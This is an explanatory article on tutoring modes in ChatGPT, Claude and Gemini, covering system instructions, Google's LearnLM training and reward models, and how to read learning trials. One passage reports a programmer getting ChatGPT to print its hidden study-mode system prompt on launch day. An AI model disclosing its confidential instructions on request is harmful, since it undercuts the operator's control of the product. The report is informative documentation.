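# Learning modes in AI assistants: how tutoring behaviour is specified, trained, tested and used

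## What is a learning mode, and how does it differ from an ordinary assistant?

A learning mode is a setting in an AI assistant that makes it guide a user towards an answer instead of giving it. Since 2024 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each added this kind of tutoring to their general assistants (Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude), mainly for students. A student who types 3x + 5 = 20 into an ordinary assistant will usually get the working and the result, x = 5. With a learning mode on, the student is more likely to get a question, such as what they could do to both sides to get 3x by itself.

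*LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2024) described the problem behind these products: developers tune today's AI systems to present information by default, while a human tutor tries to engage the learner. This default behaviour, which applies when no learning mode is on, suits most requests. Somebody who wants a recipe converted to metric units, for example, has no use for guiding questions. The default suits learners less well, partly because of how companies train these systems.

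### Why assistants answer first

A company builds an assistant by taking a model that has learned to predict text and training it further. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model on chosen examples, such as conversations that show good responses. In preference training, it asks people to rate or compare possible responses and uses their ratings to train a second model that predicts what a rater would prefer. It then adjusts the assistant towards responses that the second model scores highly. Raters can tell whether a solution to 3x + 5 = 20 is correct, clear and complete, but they can't tell whether a student who reads it will later solve 4x − 7 = 21 without the assistant, which is the result a teacher cares about.

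This kind of training therefore favours a full solution over a hint, since a hint leaves the request unmet when the response is rated. That is an inference from the procedure, but the LearnLM Team describes a similar tension. It writes that teaching behaviour is "often at odds with typical behavior of conversational AI", mainly because learning often involves discovery and cannot be reduced to a transfer of information. Raters can be asked to judge other qualities, and Google's team asked them how closely each response followed a teaching instruction. But they were still rating conversations, and the ratings did not take into account students' later test scores.

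Users face the same conflict between satisfaction now and skill later. According to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*, Drew Bent, education lead at Anthropic, traced the company's first learning mode to talks with university students who kept bringing up "brain rot". He said the students had realised that copying and pasting from a chatbot was bad for their long-term learning. This is a company's account of its own interviews, and it describes what students believe rather than what they do when a deadline is an hour away.

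### Some terms from teaching

Five terms recur in the companies' descriptions and in studies of the products:

- Unaided performance is what a learner can do later without the assistant, for example the score on a closed-book quiz after a week of homework with ChatGPT open.
- Scaffolding is temporary help, such as a hint or a smaller step, that lets a learner do what they could not yet do alone. A tutor might write out "3x = ?" for the first equation and leave that line out by the third.
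- Socratic questioning is teaching by asking questions that lead the learner to reason out the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) offers the sample question "What evidence supports your conclusion?"
- Cognitive load is the amount a learner has to hold in mind at once. A tutor lowers it by explaining one step of a long proof and waiting before going on to the next.
- Metacognition is a learner's awareness and control of their own thinking. Asking a student which topic they would least like to see on tomorrow's exam is one way to prompt it.

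Google and OpenAI both wrote the last two terms into their design principles. Gomes (2024), in *How generative AI expands curiosity and understanding with LearnLM*, listed five aims for Google's models: active learning, managed cognitive load, adaptation to the learner, curiosity and deeper metacognition. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) lists nearly the same aims, with supportive feedback in place of adaptation, though it mentions fitting lessons to the user's level elsewhere in the post. The two companies' stated aims are therefore similar, and they differ more in how they get a model to follow them.

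### Asking, instructing and training

The simplest way to get tutoring from an assistant is to ask for it. A user can tell ChatGPT to quiz them one question at a time and explain what they miss. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* advises Claude users who do not want the packaged Learning feature to describe the behaviour in their own instructions. This costs nothing and works in any assistant that follows requests well. But the user can withdraw the request in the next message, and a beginner has to know roughly what good tutoring looks like to ask for it. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) reports that learners told Google they wanted to get from quick answers to deep understanding but did not always know how.

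A company or developer can write the request once for all users in system instructions, which are text it places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Gemini gives these instructions precedence over anything the user types afterwards. They can contain firm rules ("do not reveal the answer") and looser guidance on tone. The LearnLM Team asked schools, education companies and others which abilities would be immediately useful, and they most often mentioned following such instructions to run tutor-led exercises. Teachers and developers also wanted to be confident that the tutor would keep to its instructions when a student tried to get round them.

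OpenAI built study mode with instructions rather than training because it could revise instructions quickly as students reacted. It wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that this approach led to some inconsistent behaviour and some mistakes across conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Neither *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users, nor its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions that it has done so.

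According to VentureBeat, Claude's learning modes also launched using modified system instructions rather than a specially trained model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, is consistent with this. *Output styles* describes the tool's default style as its existing system prompt (another name for system instructions) and offers the teaching styles as alternatives.

Google developed LearnLM, a family of models fine-tuned for learning, because better prompting alone was not enough to produce a meaningful learning tool, according to Heymans, a Google vice-president. She gives no measurements to support this, and OpenAI evidently considered prompting sufficient, at least for a first release. In 2025 Google brought LearnLM's abilities into Gemini 2.5, which it used for Guided Learning.

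The two companies' approaches are more similar than this suggests. The LearnLM Team expects prompting to remain the best way for makers of education products to specify behaviour, because a model fine-tuned for each application is expensive, needs upkeep, and has to compete with base models that improve rapidly. Google instead trains the model to follow whatever teaching instructions it receives, an approach it calls pedagogical instruction following. The team also chose this approach because it found ideal tutoring prohibitively hard to define across ages, subjects and cultures, and behaviour that suits one setting sometimes contradicts what suits another. A model trained this way still needs an instruction before it tutors, and without one it can answer questions as an ordinary assistant would.

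### The launches, and where the products stand

Most of the products launched within a five-month period in 2025. Anthropic began with universities in April and opened its Learning style to all Claude users in mid-August. *Anthropic extends Claude's learning mode to all users* (Çıtak, 2025) reported the opening on 15 August. ChatGPT for Teens followed a year later. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), it covers eligible teenage accounts on free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September 2026.

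| Date | Launch | What it offered at the start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | LearnLM (Google) | Gemini-based models fine-tuned for learning, for use in Google's products | Gomes |
| 2 April 2025 | Learning mode in Claude for Education (Anthropic) | Guiding questions for university users, within saved Projects | Anthropic |
| 29 July 2025 | Study mode in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A switch for logged-in users on Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans | OpenAI |
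| 6 August 2025 | Guided Learning in Gemini (Google) | Open-ended questions and step-by-step help, with diagrams, videos and quizzes | Heymans |
| Mid-August 2025 | Learning modes for all Claude users (Anthropic) | A Learning style in the Claude app; two teaching styles in Claude Code | Engadget |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI) | Study mode, with reminders that steer teenagers towards it during homework | OpenAI |

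Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory styles show the difference between a learning mode and an assistant that explains its work. In the Learning style, Claude occasionally stops, marks a gap in the program and asks the user to fill it with five to ten lines of code. In the Explanatory style, Claude finishes the whole task and adds commentary on its choices. The commentary may well be instructive, but Claude withholds none of the code, so the user can take it and ignore the commentary.

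OpenAI has made study mode easier to access since its launch and now offers it on all ChatGPT plans and with every model. Users cannot turn it on in temporary chats, projects or custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose). Some university administrators can require it. OpenAI warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, in which case the user can ask for hints instead.

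Ordinary assistants now have study tools too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to study mode itself between mid-August and the end of October 2026, but over that period OpenAI added interactive quizzes (14 August) and flashcards (22 September) to regular conversations. Students can now practise without a learning mode, and even a learning mode occasionally gives them a plain answer. Turning one on is therefore better understood as changing how readily the assistant gives the answer.

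Students who have never heard of Claude's learning mode are now less likely to find it. In 2025, users picked Learning from a menu of response styles. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* shows that by early June 2026 the company had announced that it would remove this menu and most of its styles. Learning is still available as a skill, Anthropic's term for a repeatable workflow that a user can give to Claude. Users have to search for it in a directory, install it and then activate it in a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, skills carried over into the redesigned Claude that the company began rolling out on 16 September 2026. These changes don't alter what Learning does for students who already want it.

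### How to read a trial

Three claims about these products are easily confused: that a model behaves like a good tutor, that its users learn more, and that users want to be tutored. Teachers can judge the model's behaviour by reading transcripts, and usage records can show how often students choose guidance. Finding out whether students learn more requires testing them, and the most reliable way to attribute a difference in their scores to the product is a randomised trial, which assigns people or classes to conditions by chance.

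Suppose a school runs a randomised trial with 400 students. It draws lots to offer 200 of them a learning mode for a term, while the other 200 have only the ordinary assistant. All 400 then sit the same test without AI. The students offered the learning mode average 64, and the others average 62. The lottery matters because keen students are more likely to turn on a learning mode and would probably have scored higher anyway. Drawing lots spreads keenness, and every other trait that might affect the result, roughly evenly across the two groups.

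Now suppose that only 100 of the 200 students offered the learning mode ever used it. Comparing only those 100 with the comparison group would bring back the bias that the lottery removed, because they chose to use the tool. Researchers therefore usually keep everyone in the group to which the lottery assigned them. The resulting difference, here 2 points, is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not people used it. If the offer did nothing for students who ignored it, the average gain among users was 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. A school deciding whether to buy access will care most about the 2 points, while a researcher asking whether guidance works will also want an estimate for those who used it. A small intention-to-treat effect can mean that the tool teaches little or that few students used it, and the share of users helps to show which.

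Two points on one test may be worth more or less than two points on another, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve and the SD is 10 points, about two thirds of students score within 10 points of the average. The effect in the example is then 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 58th percentile. But in a selective class whose scores have an SD of only 5 points, the same 2-point gain would count as 0.4 SD, even though the students had learned no more.

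Chance also leaves a margin of error. With 200 students in each group and an SD of 10, the 95% confidence interval (a range that, over many repeated trials, would contain the true effect about 95% of the time) runs from almost 0 to almost 4 points. The school's result is therefore compatible with either a worthwhile gain or almost no gain. If the school had assigned whole classes instead of individual students, the interval would usually be wider, because classmates share a teacher and their scores tend to be similar.

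The size of an effect means little unless we know what the learning mode was compared with. A trial that compares it with no help at all cannot show that guiding students works better than giving them answers, since an ordinary assistant might have produced the same gain. How students are tested matters just as much. If they can use the assistant during the test, their scores measure the student and the software together. If the questions repeat the term's homework, high scores may depend heavily on memory. Success on new problems that differ from those practised, which researchers call transfer, is better evidence that a student can use the method.

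## How do written instructions make an assistant tutor?

An assistant writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far, including system instructions that the user never sees. If those instructions tell it not to do homework, a hint becomes a more likely reply to a maths problem than a finished solution. The company does not have to change the model. ChatGPT's study mode is the easiest case to examine, because OpenAI has described what it wanted the instructions to achieve and users have extracted their text.

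OpenAI had five aims for study mode: active participation, managed cognitive load, metacognition, curiosity and supportive feedback. These aims are much less specific than the extracted text. Telling a model to "manage cognitive load", for example, does not determine whether its next reply should contain one step of a proof or three.

### The text behind study mode

On 29 July 2025, the day study mode launched, the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to print an exact copy of its study mode instructions. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, Willison (2025) reported that a few approaches all produced the same text, so he thought it was genuine. He posted the text on the code-sharing site GitHub under his username, simonw (2025).

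A model can make up plausible instructions when someone asks for them, but made-up text would probably vary between attempts. On the same day, brumar posted a second extraction in *openAI study mode (unconfirmed)*. It begins with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions on personality and tools, followed by study rules that start with the same wording as Willison's text. In a comment under Willison's copy, brumar said that the two matched. Study mode therefore added to the usual instructions rather than replacing them. This was the text in July 2025, and OpenAI may well have rewritten it since, as it chose instructions partly so that it could.

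The text is short, at roughly 430 words. It opens by informing the model that the user is studying and that the rules hold whatever other instructions follow. Five numbered rules come next, each with a different effect on what ChatGPT writes:

1. Get to know the user. If ChatGPT does not know the student's goals or school level, it should ask before it starts. The first reply may therefore contain a question about the student and nothing about the problem. OpenAI's writers wanted this step kept light. If the student ignores the question, ChatGPT should aim its explanations at the American 10th grade, which is around age 15 or 16.
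2. Build on existing knowledge. ChatGPT should connect each new idea to something the student already knows. A student who can multiply out brackets, for instance, would hear that factorising is the same operation in reverse.
3. Guide users towards answers. Questions, hints and small steps take the place of the solution. This rule changes the reply most, because it removes the very thing the student asked for.
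4. Check and reinforce. After a hard part, ChatGPT should confirm that the student can restate the idea or use it, and it can add a short summary or a memory aid. The rule matters most once the student has the right answer. An ordinary assistant has finished by then, while study mode still has a reason to ask why the answer works.
5. Vary the rhythm. ChatGPT should mix explanations and questions with activities such as role play, practice rounds or having the student teach the material back. Without this rule, a model that took the third one literally might ask questions and do nothing else.

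A ban in capital letters follows these rules: "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM". The ending repeats the ban in different words and adds the most precise instruction in the text. If a student types a maths or logic problem, or uploads a picture of one, ChatGPT must not solve it in its first response. It should go through the problem one step at a time, ask a single question at each step and wait for the student to respond.

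Other lines require ChatGPT to give the student two tries in a practice quiz before revealing the answer. It should also correct mistakes kindly and as they happen, and never send an essay-length message.

Most of OpenAI's aims are fairly easy to match to these lines. The limits on length and on the number of questions keep cognitive load down. Having students explain an idea back makes them check their own understanding, which is metacognition. Corrections and quiz reviews provide feedback, and nearly every rule involves active participation. No line mentions curiosity, which is also one of the aims, though the rule about varying activities probably comes closest. OpenAI may have expected a warm tone and some variety to be enough to encourage it.

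The ban on answers applies to the student's own work. For new concepts, the extracted text allows the assistant to explain, then ask questions or run a practice round. In a hands-on test, Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* found that Study Mode immediately gave a short, correct explanation when asked for a general sense of scientific notation. An ordinary ChatGPT reply would probably have been longer. *ChatGPT’s new Study Mode is designed to help you learn* reports that an OpenAI employee compared the usual summary to "a mini textbook chapter".

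ChatGPT therefore has to decide which kind of request it has received, and some requests fit both. In one sample prompt on OpenAI's help page, a student asks for a full worked example on factorising quadratics and then a similar problem to try alone. This is sound teaching, but if the student supplies a homework question as the example, answering the same request means doing the student's homework.

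### One equation, answered and tutored

Suppose a student asks for the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which are the values of x that make the equation true. With study mode off, ChatGPT would typically give a full worked solution in one message. It would point out that −2 and −3 multiply to 6 and add up to −5, rewrite the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and conclude that x = 2 or x = 3.

Under the July 2025 instructions the same request could take five shorter replies. The conversation described here is an illustration and not a transcript.

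In its first reply, ChatGPT offers to work through the equation with the student and asks whether they have factorised a quadratic before. It asks this because of the first rule. The reply contains no algebra because the instructions ban solving a maths problem in the first response.

The student replies that the class covered factorising last week but they have forgotten how to start. ChatGPT reminds them that when you multiply out (x + a)(x + b), a and b multiply to give the last term and add up to the number in front of x. It then asks which pairs of whole numbers multiply to 6. The reminder follows the rule on existing knowledge, since the student probably still remembers how to multiply out brackets. The question is a small step, as the third rule requires, because the student only has to think about the product for now.

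The student answers "2 and 3". Those numbers multiply to 6, but they add up to 5, and the equation needs −5. ChatGPT confirms that the product is right and asks what the two numbers add up to, so that the student can find the mistake without being given the minus signs. The correction is kind and immediate, as instructed, and the reply still asks only one question.

The student then loses patience and writes "just tell me". No line in the extracted text specifically covers this request. The general ban on giving answers still applies, although the specific ban on solving the problem covered only the first response. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), ChatGPT responds to an outright request for the answer by reminding the student that working it out is a better way to learn. So ChatGPT's fourth reply gives that reminder in a sentence and offers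 a bigger hint, that both numbers need a minus sign, which turns the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. It then asks what must be true if two brackets multiply to zero.

The student sees that one of the brackets has to be zero and writes that x is 2 or 3. In its fifth reply, ChatGPT confirms this and asks the student to explain why a product of zero means one bracket must be zero, as the fourth rule requires. If the explanation is sound, ChatGPT can change the activity and ask the student to solve x² − 7x + 10 = 0 without hints, which fits the fifth rule.

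The reply to "just tell me" is the hardest one to get right. ChatGPT wrote out the factorised equation, which was most of the work that the exercise was meant to practise. A strict teacher might say it had given in, but one who could see that the student was about to quit might have done the same. The instructions set a limit of two tries for quizzes but none for homework, so the model has to judge when another hint stops helping. It could also give the answer, "x = 2 or x = 3", at once, and OpenAI now warns users that direct answers sometimes happen. A student who still wants the answer can switch study mode off and ask again.

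### Claude's Learning style and its versions for programmers

Anthropic listed four behaviours for the Learning mode it offered universities in April 2025. Claude would ask how the student would approach a problem before offering a solution, question them about their evidence, highlight the principle behind the exercise, and supply templates for research papers, study guides and outlines. Study mode's extracted text includes nothing like these templates, which give students the structure of an essay and leave the content to them. Anthropic opened the Learning style to everyone that August, and Tom's Guide's *Claude’s new ‘learning modes’ take on ChatGPT’s Study Mode* reported that Claude would also challenge the user's assumptions. Given the same quadratic, Claude would probably begin by asking how the student wanted to tackle it, whereas ChatGPT, following study mode's first rule, would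 be more likely to ask about their level.

People who use Claude Code usually need a working program by the end of the session, so its two teaching styles withhold much less. In the Explanatory style, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude adds short blocks labelled Insight, each with two or three points about the code it has written or the user's wider project. If a programmer asks for a sign-up form, Claude builds the whole form and might add a note on why it checks for duplicate email addresses on the server. The notes appear in the conversation, not in the program's files.

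The Learning style has the same notes. Claude handles routine work itself and leaves gaps for the user to fill at real design decisions, such as how to handle errors or a business rule that has more than one valid solution. For each gap, it sends a request explaining what it has already built, what the user should write and what they should consider, then waits. Once the user has written the code, Claude adds one Insight about it and continues.

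Tessl's *Claude Code now lets you customize its communication style* gives the example of a Battleship game, in which players guess where the other side's ships are. Claude explains how it has structured the game and leaves a gap in the function that picks the computer's next shot. It suggests approaches, such as firing at random or aiming where a ship is most likely to be, and the user has to choose one and write the code.

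Study mode and Claude Code's Learning style therefore leave different work to the user. In study mode's quadratic example, the student was supposed to take every step that needed thought, however basic. In Claude Code, the user makes a few decisions inside a program that Claude has mostly written. The Learning style probably suits a junior developer who knows the language but lacks judgement. A beginner who can't yet write a loop may get little practice at it, since Claude is likely to treat loops as routine and write them itself.

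Anthropic also designed both teaching styles to produce longer responses than the default, while OpenAI's rules for study mode call for short ones.

Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude follows an output style but that "nothing enforces it". For anything that has to happen every time, Anthropic points programmers to hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. A hook can make sure that tests run after every edit, but it would be much harder to write one that detects whether a hint has given too much away.

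### Fast revision and inconsistent behaviour

OpenAI chose instructions because they can be revised quickly, which is an advantage over training. If students find the opening question about their level tiresome, someone can soften a sentence in the instructions and the next conversation will use the new version. To make the same change through training, a company has to prepare examples, retrain the model and check that nothing else has become worse. Willison remarked on how much AI companies get from careful use of system prompts, in this case an entire new feature.

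Anthropic has already revised how Claude Code's learning modes work, which it could do by editing text. VentureBeat reported at launch that the modes worked by leaving out Claude Code's usual efficiency-focused instructions. Anthropic's current documentation says the built-in styles instead keep the standard engineering instructions and add their own.

The inconsistency that OpenAI had accepted in return was visible the day after study mode launched, when Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, compared it on two of OpenAI's models. With o3, a reasoning model available to paying subscribers, ChatGPT gave a short response that prompted him to recall what he had already studied on related topics. With GPT-4o, the default model at the time and the one free users had, study mode broke the topic down but simply answered the question.

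This was one person's informal comparison, but it is informative because Willison had extracted the rules from the same model, GPT-4o, a day earlier. The model could reproduce word for word the rule against giving answers and still give an answer. Giving a model an instruction evidently does not ensure that it will follow it, and how well it does so depends on its training. At launch, students on the free plan could therefore get a weaker tutor than subscribers, even though both had turned on the same feature.

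A company can reduce this kind of variation by training the behaviour into the model, as OpenAI planned to do. Its help page does not state whether the behaviour now comes from instructions, training or both. The page's warning about direct answers does not show which, because a trained model could also give them. OpenAI has since replaced the models that Furze tried, and newer ones may follow the rules more closely even if the rules are the same.

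Anthropic's intentions are less clear. VentureBeat also reported that Anthropic planned to train the behaviour into its core models. But the quotation next to that claim matches OpenAI's study mode announcement almost word for word, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic intended.

### A hands-on comparison of the three modes

The most detailed public comparison of the three companies' modes comes from Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025), in *TeachLM*. They held dozens of conversations by hand with Claude Sonnet 4 in Learning mode, GPT-5 in study mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Guided Learning, on topics ranging from simple quadratic equations to Latin and the physics of black holes. They could not test the modes at scale because none was available through an API (a connection that lets software send a model thousands of messages automatically). They call their assessment informal and give no counts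 or scores.

They also have a commercial interest in the result. Perczel and Chow run Polygence, a company that sells one-to-one tutoring by people with advanced degrees, and Demszky worked on the paper as a consultant. TeachLM is their model, fine-tuned on records of Polygence's tutoring, and the paper argues that instructions alone cannot produce a good tutor. The comparison is useful as a list of faults to look out for, but it can't show how common they are.

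| What the testers looked at | ChatGPT (study mode) | Gemini (Guided Learning) | Claude (Learning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out the student's level, goals and motivation | Practically no time spent | Practically no time spent | Practically no time spent |
| Type of question | Multiple choice, typically with three options | Multiple choice, typically with three options | Multiple choice, typically with three options |
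| Questions per message | Usually exactly one | Usually exactly one | Many, as in ordinary Claude |
| Length | Wordy, though less than the ordinary model | Wordy, though less than the ordinary model | Wordy, though less than the ordinary model |
| When the student is confused or stuck | Gives answers away with minimal prompting | Rephrases the problem repeatedly | Rephrases the problem repeatedly |

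Perczel and colleagues guessed that an instruction caused the single question at the end of each message. For ChatGPT, the extracted July 2025 text supports them, since it rules out more than one question at a time. They consider this better than the three or four questions that ordinary models put into a message when they ask any. The human tutors in Polygence's records averaged 1.5. But a fixed limit is a coarse rule, because a good tutor might ask two linked questions, or none when the student needs a moment to think.

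The finding about the student's level is harder to reconcile with the instructions, because their first rule is to get to know the user. That rule also includes a reminder to keep this light, and ChatGPT may have followed that reminder more closely than the rest of the rule. When a model did ask about prior knowledge, the testers saw little sign that it used the answer later in the conversation.

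Other users have had better results. La Nación's *Study Mode de ChatGPT* describes tests in which study mode asked about the level of an economics problem before proposing to work through it step by step. When asked about the difference between two English tenses, it first checked whether the user had mastered the simpler one, then adjusted its explanation. These are a few examples from a newspaper, but they suggest that the behaviour varies between conversations, as OpenAI warned. OpenAI's help page also recommends that students state their level, topic and goal in the first message, which gives ChatGPT the information whether or not it would have asked.

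The testers found, as Furze had, that ChatGPT gave answers away. They used GPT-5 and he used GPT-4o, so the fault was not confined to one older model, at least in 2025. They also saw Gemini and Claude repeatedly rephrase questions, which fails the student in a different way. A student who answers "2 and 3" to the quadratic might have overlooked the minus sign or might not know that two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Restating the question helps only with the first problem.

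All three models also grew wordier as conversations went on. The paper suggests, but did not test, that instructions may lose influence as the conversation fills more of the text the model has to consider. If so, study mode would follow its instructions most closely in the first few replies and least closely late in a long revision session.

Perczel and colleagues accept that a company could fix each of these faults with a targeted instruction, but they argue that the list of instructions would never end, because good teaching depends on too many details of the student and the situation. They base this partly on their own attempt to build a tutor, PolyPilot, by prompting GPT-4 in early 2024. They began with one prompt for each of five stages of a student project, and the prompts soon grew to 500 to 1,000 words as the team dealt with new cases. GPT-4 could not follow all the instructions.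 Splitting the stages into smaller ones, with prompts of 200 to 300 words, helped, and the team later added checkpoints where a human tutor reviewed progress. In early 2025, after 71 students had used PolyPilot and the team had tried several newer models, they concluded that prompting was still not enough.

PolyPilot's failure is relevant to study mode, whose text falls between those two lengths, but it is weak evidence about whether a few hundred words can now keep an assistant from solving a quadratic for a student. PolyPilot had the harder job of steering students through a long research project, and models have improved a great deal since.

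It is also hard to blame instructions alone for what the testers saw. The testers describe all three modes as products of prompting, but they also note that Guided Learning integrates LearnLM, Google's family of models trained for teaching. Gemini still offered multiple-choice questions, spent little time on the student's level and rephrased when it should have diagnosed. If the informal tests are a fair guide, Google's training by 2025 had not removed those habits either.

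## How is tutoring trained into a model?

Google's researchers tried prompting a model to tutor before they trained one to do it. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) reported that prompting worked for simple instructions, such as asking for the user's grade level and choosing words to suit it. But they found most of teaching too nuanced to explain in a prompt, and the results were inconsistent. They concluded that there is a limit to how far a prompt can change the behaviour a model learned in earlier training.

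The team turned to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations. If the examples contain enough good hints, the model can learn to give them without anyone stating the rule behind a good hint. But people still have to collect the examples and decide which are good, and both proved hard in education.

### Google's first tutor

Research on teaching gave the team no agreed standard to copy. One review of only nine sources produced thirty principles of instruction. Many studies test small groups of similar people in a single subject, so their results may not hold for other learners or subjects. A tutor also has to combine many choices, such as the time between practice sessions and the number of worked examples per question, and the best combination depends on the learner and the subject.

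So the team held workshops in the UK with 60 learners and 34 educators, and interviewed six teachers and academics, to find out what they wanted. Researchers also posed as an AI tutor for three adults learning to program in Python. The team drew principles from the interviews with educators, such as asking questions to find out what a learner has misunderstood and not giving away solutions prematurely. Few teachers would object to these principles, but the second doesn't specify when giving a solution is premature.

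Examples of tutoring were also scarce. The team knew of only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, and all had faults such as low teaching quality or small size. The team made five datasets of its own.

| Dataset | How Google made it | Strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | Paid learners and educators to talk through a text chat | Real teaching, but uneven, with off-topic remarks about time running out |
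| AI role-play | Had one model play the tutor and another the learner, and told the tutor model when the learner was making a mistake | Consistent over long conversations, but sometimes stilted |
| Maths dialogues | Turned word problems with human-written solutions into conversations | Reliable maths, with wording by a model |
| Golden conversations | Worked with teachers to write a small number of model lessons, with some AI help | Showed all the behaviours the team wanted, but took a lot of labour |
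| Safety | Wrote examples of safe behaviour specific to teaching | Covered risks rather than teaching skill |

Google trained five successive models on different mixtures of this data. Only the first two were trained on the paid human tutoring. The fifth, LearnLM-Tutor, used the other four datasets and gave extra weight to the golden conversations. Jurenka and colleagues found the human tutoring of limited value because human tutors behave differently from what people expect of an AI tutor. The more synthetic examples helped the models with substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake, while the teachers' examples were better for style, including when to pause and how to encourage.

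Educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor to a prompted Gemini 1.0 on most of the teaching qualities they rated. The training did not clearly reduce accuracy. Raters fully verified 93% of the tutor's factual messages and 96% of Gemini's, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the advantage of a separately trained tutor was already shrinking. The fourth model had far outperformed PaLM 2, the older Google model it was built from. The fifth, which differed from the fourth mainly in being built from Gemini 1.0, had a much smaller lead over a prompted Gemini 1.0. The comparison was somewhat unfair to LearnLM-Tutor, which had only supervised fine-tuning, while Gemini had also had reinforcement learning (training in which a model generates responses and gets a score for each).

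### Training on instructions and conversations together

In *LearnLM* (December 2024), Google moved to pedagogical instruction following, which trains a model to tutor as its system instructions direct. Each conversation in the new fine-tuning data begins with a system instruction that describes the teaching in that conversation.

Suppose two training examples contain the same student request, for the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, but open with different instructions. The first instruction is to ask one question at a time and never reveal the answer, so the tutor asks which pairs of whole numbers multiply to 6. The second is to work through one problem in full and then set a similar one, so the tutor factorises the equation and solves it. The model can learn which behaviour goes with which instruction, whereas without the instructions it would see the same question followed by contradictory replies.

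The instructions in training examples have to be specific. If one example gives a hint and another gives a solution, but both begin with "be a helpful tutor", that line doesn't help the model predict which response comes next. The LearnLM Team found that general or vague instructions are counterproductive because the model learns to ignore them.

The team's sample instructions for testing show how much teachers' demands can differ. The instruction for an introductory Python course calls for brief replies that guide the student without giving away code, and includes two threats to fire the model as a tutor if it disobeys. In the one for a student reading *Hamlet*, the tutor is told to make a plan, guide the student through it and finish once the student has shown understanding. An algebra instruction explains active learning, then calls for hints and encouragement. A model trained on one fixed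 style would probably suit some of these lessons better than others, so the team left the choice of style to teachers and developers.

Supervised fine-tuning made the model somewhat better at following instructions, but reinforcement learning was significantly more effective. For this stage, the team again began each conversation with a different teaching instruction. Raters labelled the model's replies by how closely they followed the instruction, and Google used the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what a rater would prefer.

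### How preferences become scores

*LearnLM* describes the reward model in words. The standard formula for learning from pairwise preferences, conditioned on the instructions, is

P(a preferred to b | s, h) = σ(r(s, h, a) − r(s, h, b))

Here s is the system instruction, h is the conversation so far, and a and b are two possible replies. The reward model gives each reply a score r. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

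This example uses the student who answered "2 and 3" when asked for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to −5. Reply a gives a hint, confirming that the product is right and asking what the two numbers add up to. Reply b gives the solution, pointing out that both numbers need a minus sign and concluding that x = 2 or x = 3. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| System instruction | Score of the hint (a) | Score of the solution (b) | Probability that a rater prefers the hint |
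|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question at a time and do not reveal the answer | 1.8 | 0.3 | σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 |
| Correct the student's finished work and show the full solution | 0.2 | 1.6 | σ(−1.4) ≈ 0.20 |

Both rows contain the same replies, but the instructions differ, so a different reply should be preferred in each. A reward model without access to the instruction would have to score each reply the same in both rows, and would probably favour whichever kind of reply raters chose more often.

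The reward model learns its scores from the raters' choices. For each pair, the usual training penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose. In the first row, the penalty is about 0.20 if the rater chose the hint and 1.70 if the rater chose the solution. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty across all pairs. Google then trains the tutor to produce replies that score highly.

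Raters also decide what an instruction means. One rater may think "both numbers need a minus sign" is a fair hint, while another may think it reveals the answer. The LearnLM Team credits much of the benefit of reinforcement learning to such judgements, which often involve subtle distinctions about how to follow an instruction in a long conversation. The raters' ideas of good teaching therefore enter the model whenever an instruction leaves room for interpretation, which makes Google's approach less neutral than it first appears.

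### Mixing tutoring into Gemini

Google trained its first tutors after Gemini's ordinary training was complete. Training a model only on tutoring at that point can make it lose other skills. For LearnLM, which started from Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google instead mixed teaching data into the general data at every later stage of Gemini's training (supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning), a method it calls co-training.

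The teaching instructions made it possible to mix tutoring examples with Gemini's general data, which is full of direct answers and would otherwise conflict with examples of a tutor withholding them. Because a teaching instruction precedes every tutoring example, the model can learn to withhold answers when given such an instruction and to provide them otherwise. The mixture also continues to train the model in reasoning, factual accuracy and safety. Google can add the same teaching data to the next Gemini, which addresses the shrinking advantage.

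Google had already added some of the data to Gemini 2.0 by the time it published *LearnLM*. According to *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), LearnLM's teaching abilities were also in Gemini 2.5, the model later used for Guided Learning, by May 2025.

In describing LearnLM's training, Google leaves out important details, such as how many conversations and ratings it used and what share of the mixture was teaching data. It says some of the improvements went into Gemini 2.0 but not which ones. Both LearnLM reports and the arena paper predate Guided Learning, so they can't show how much of that product's behaviour comes from training and how much from the instructions Google gives it.

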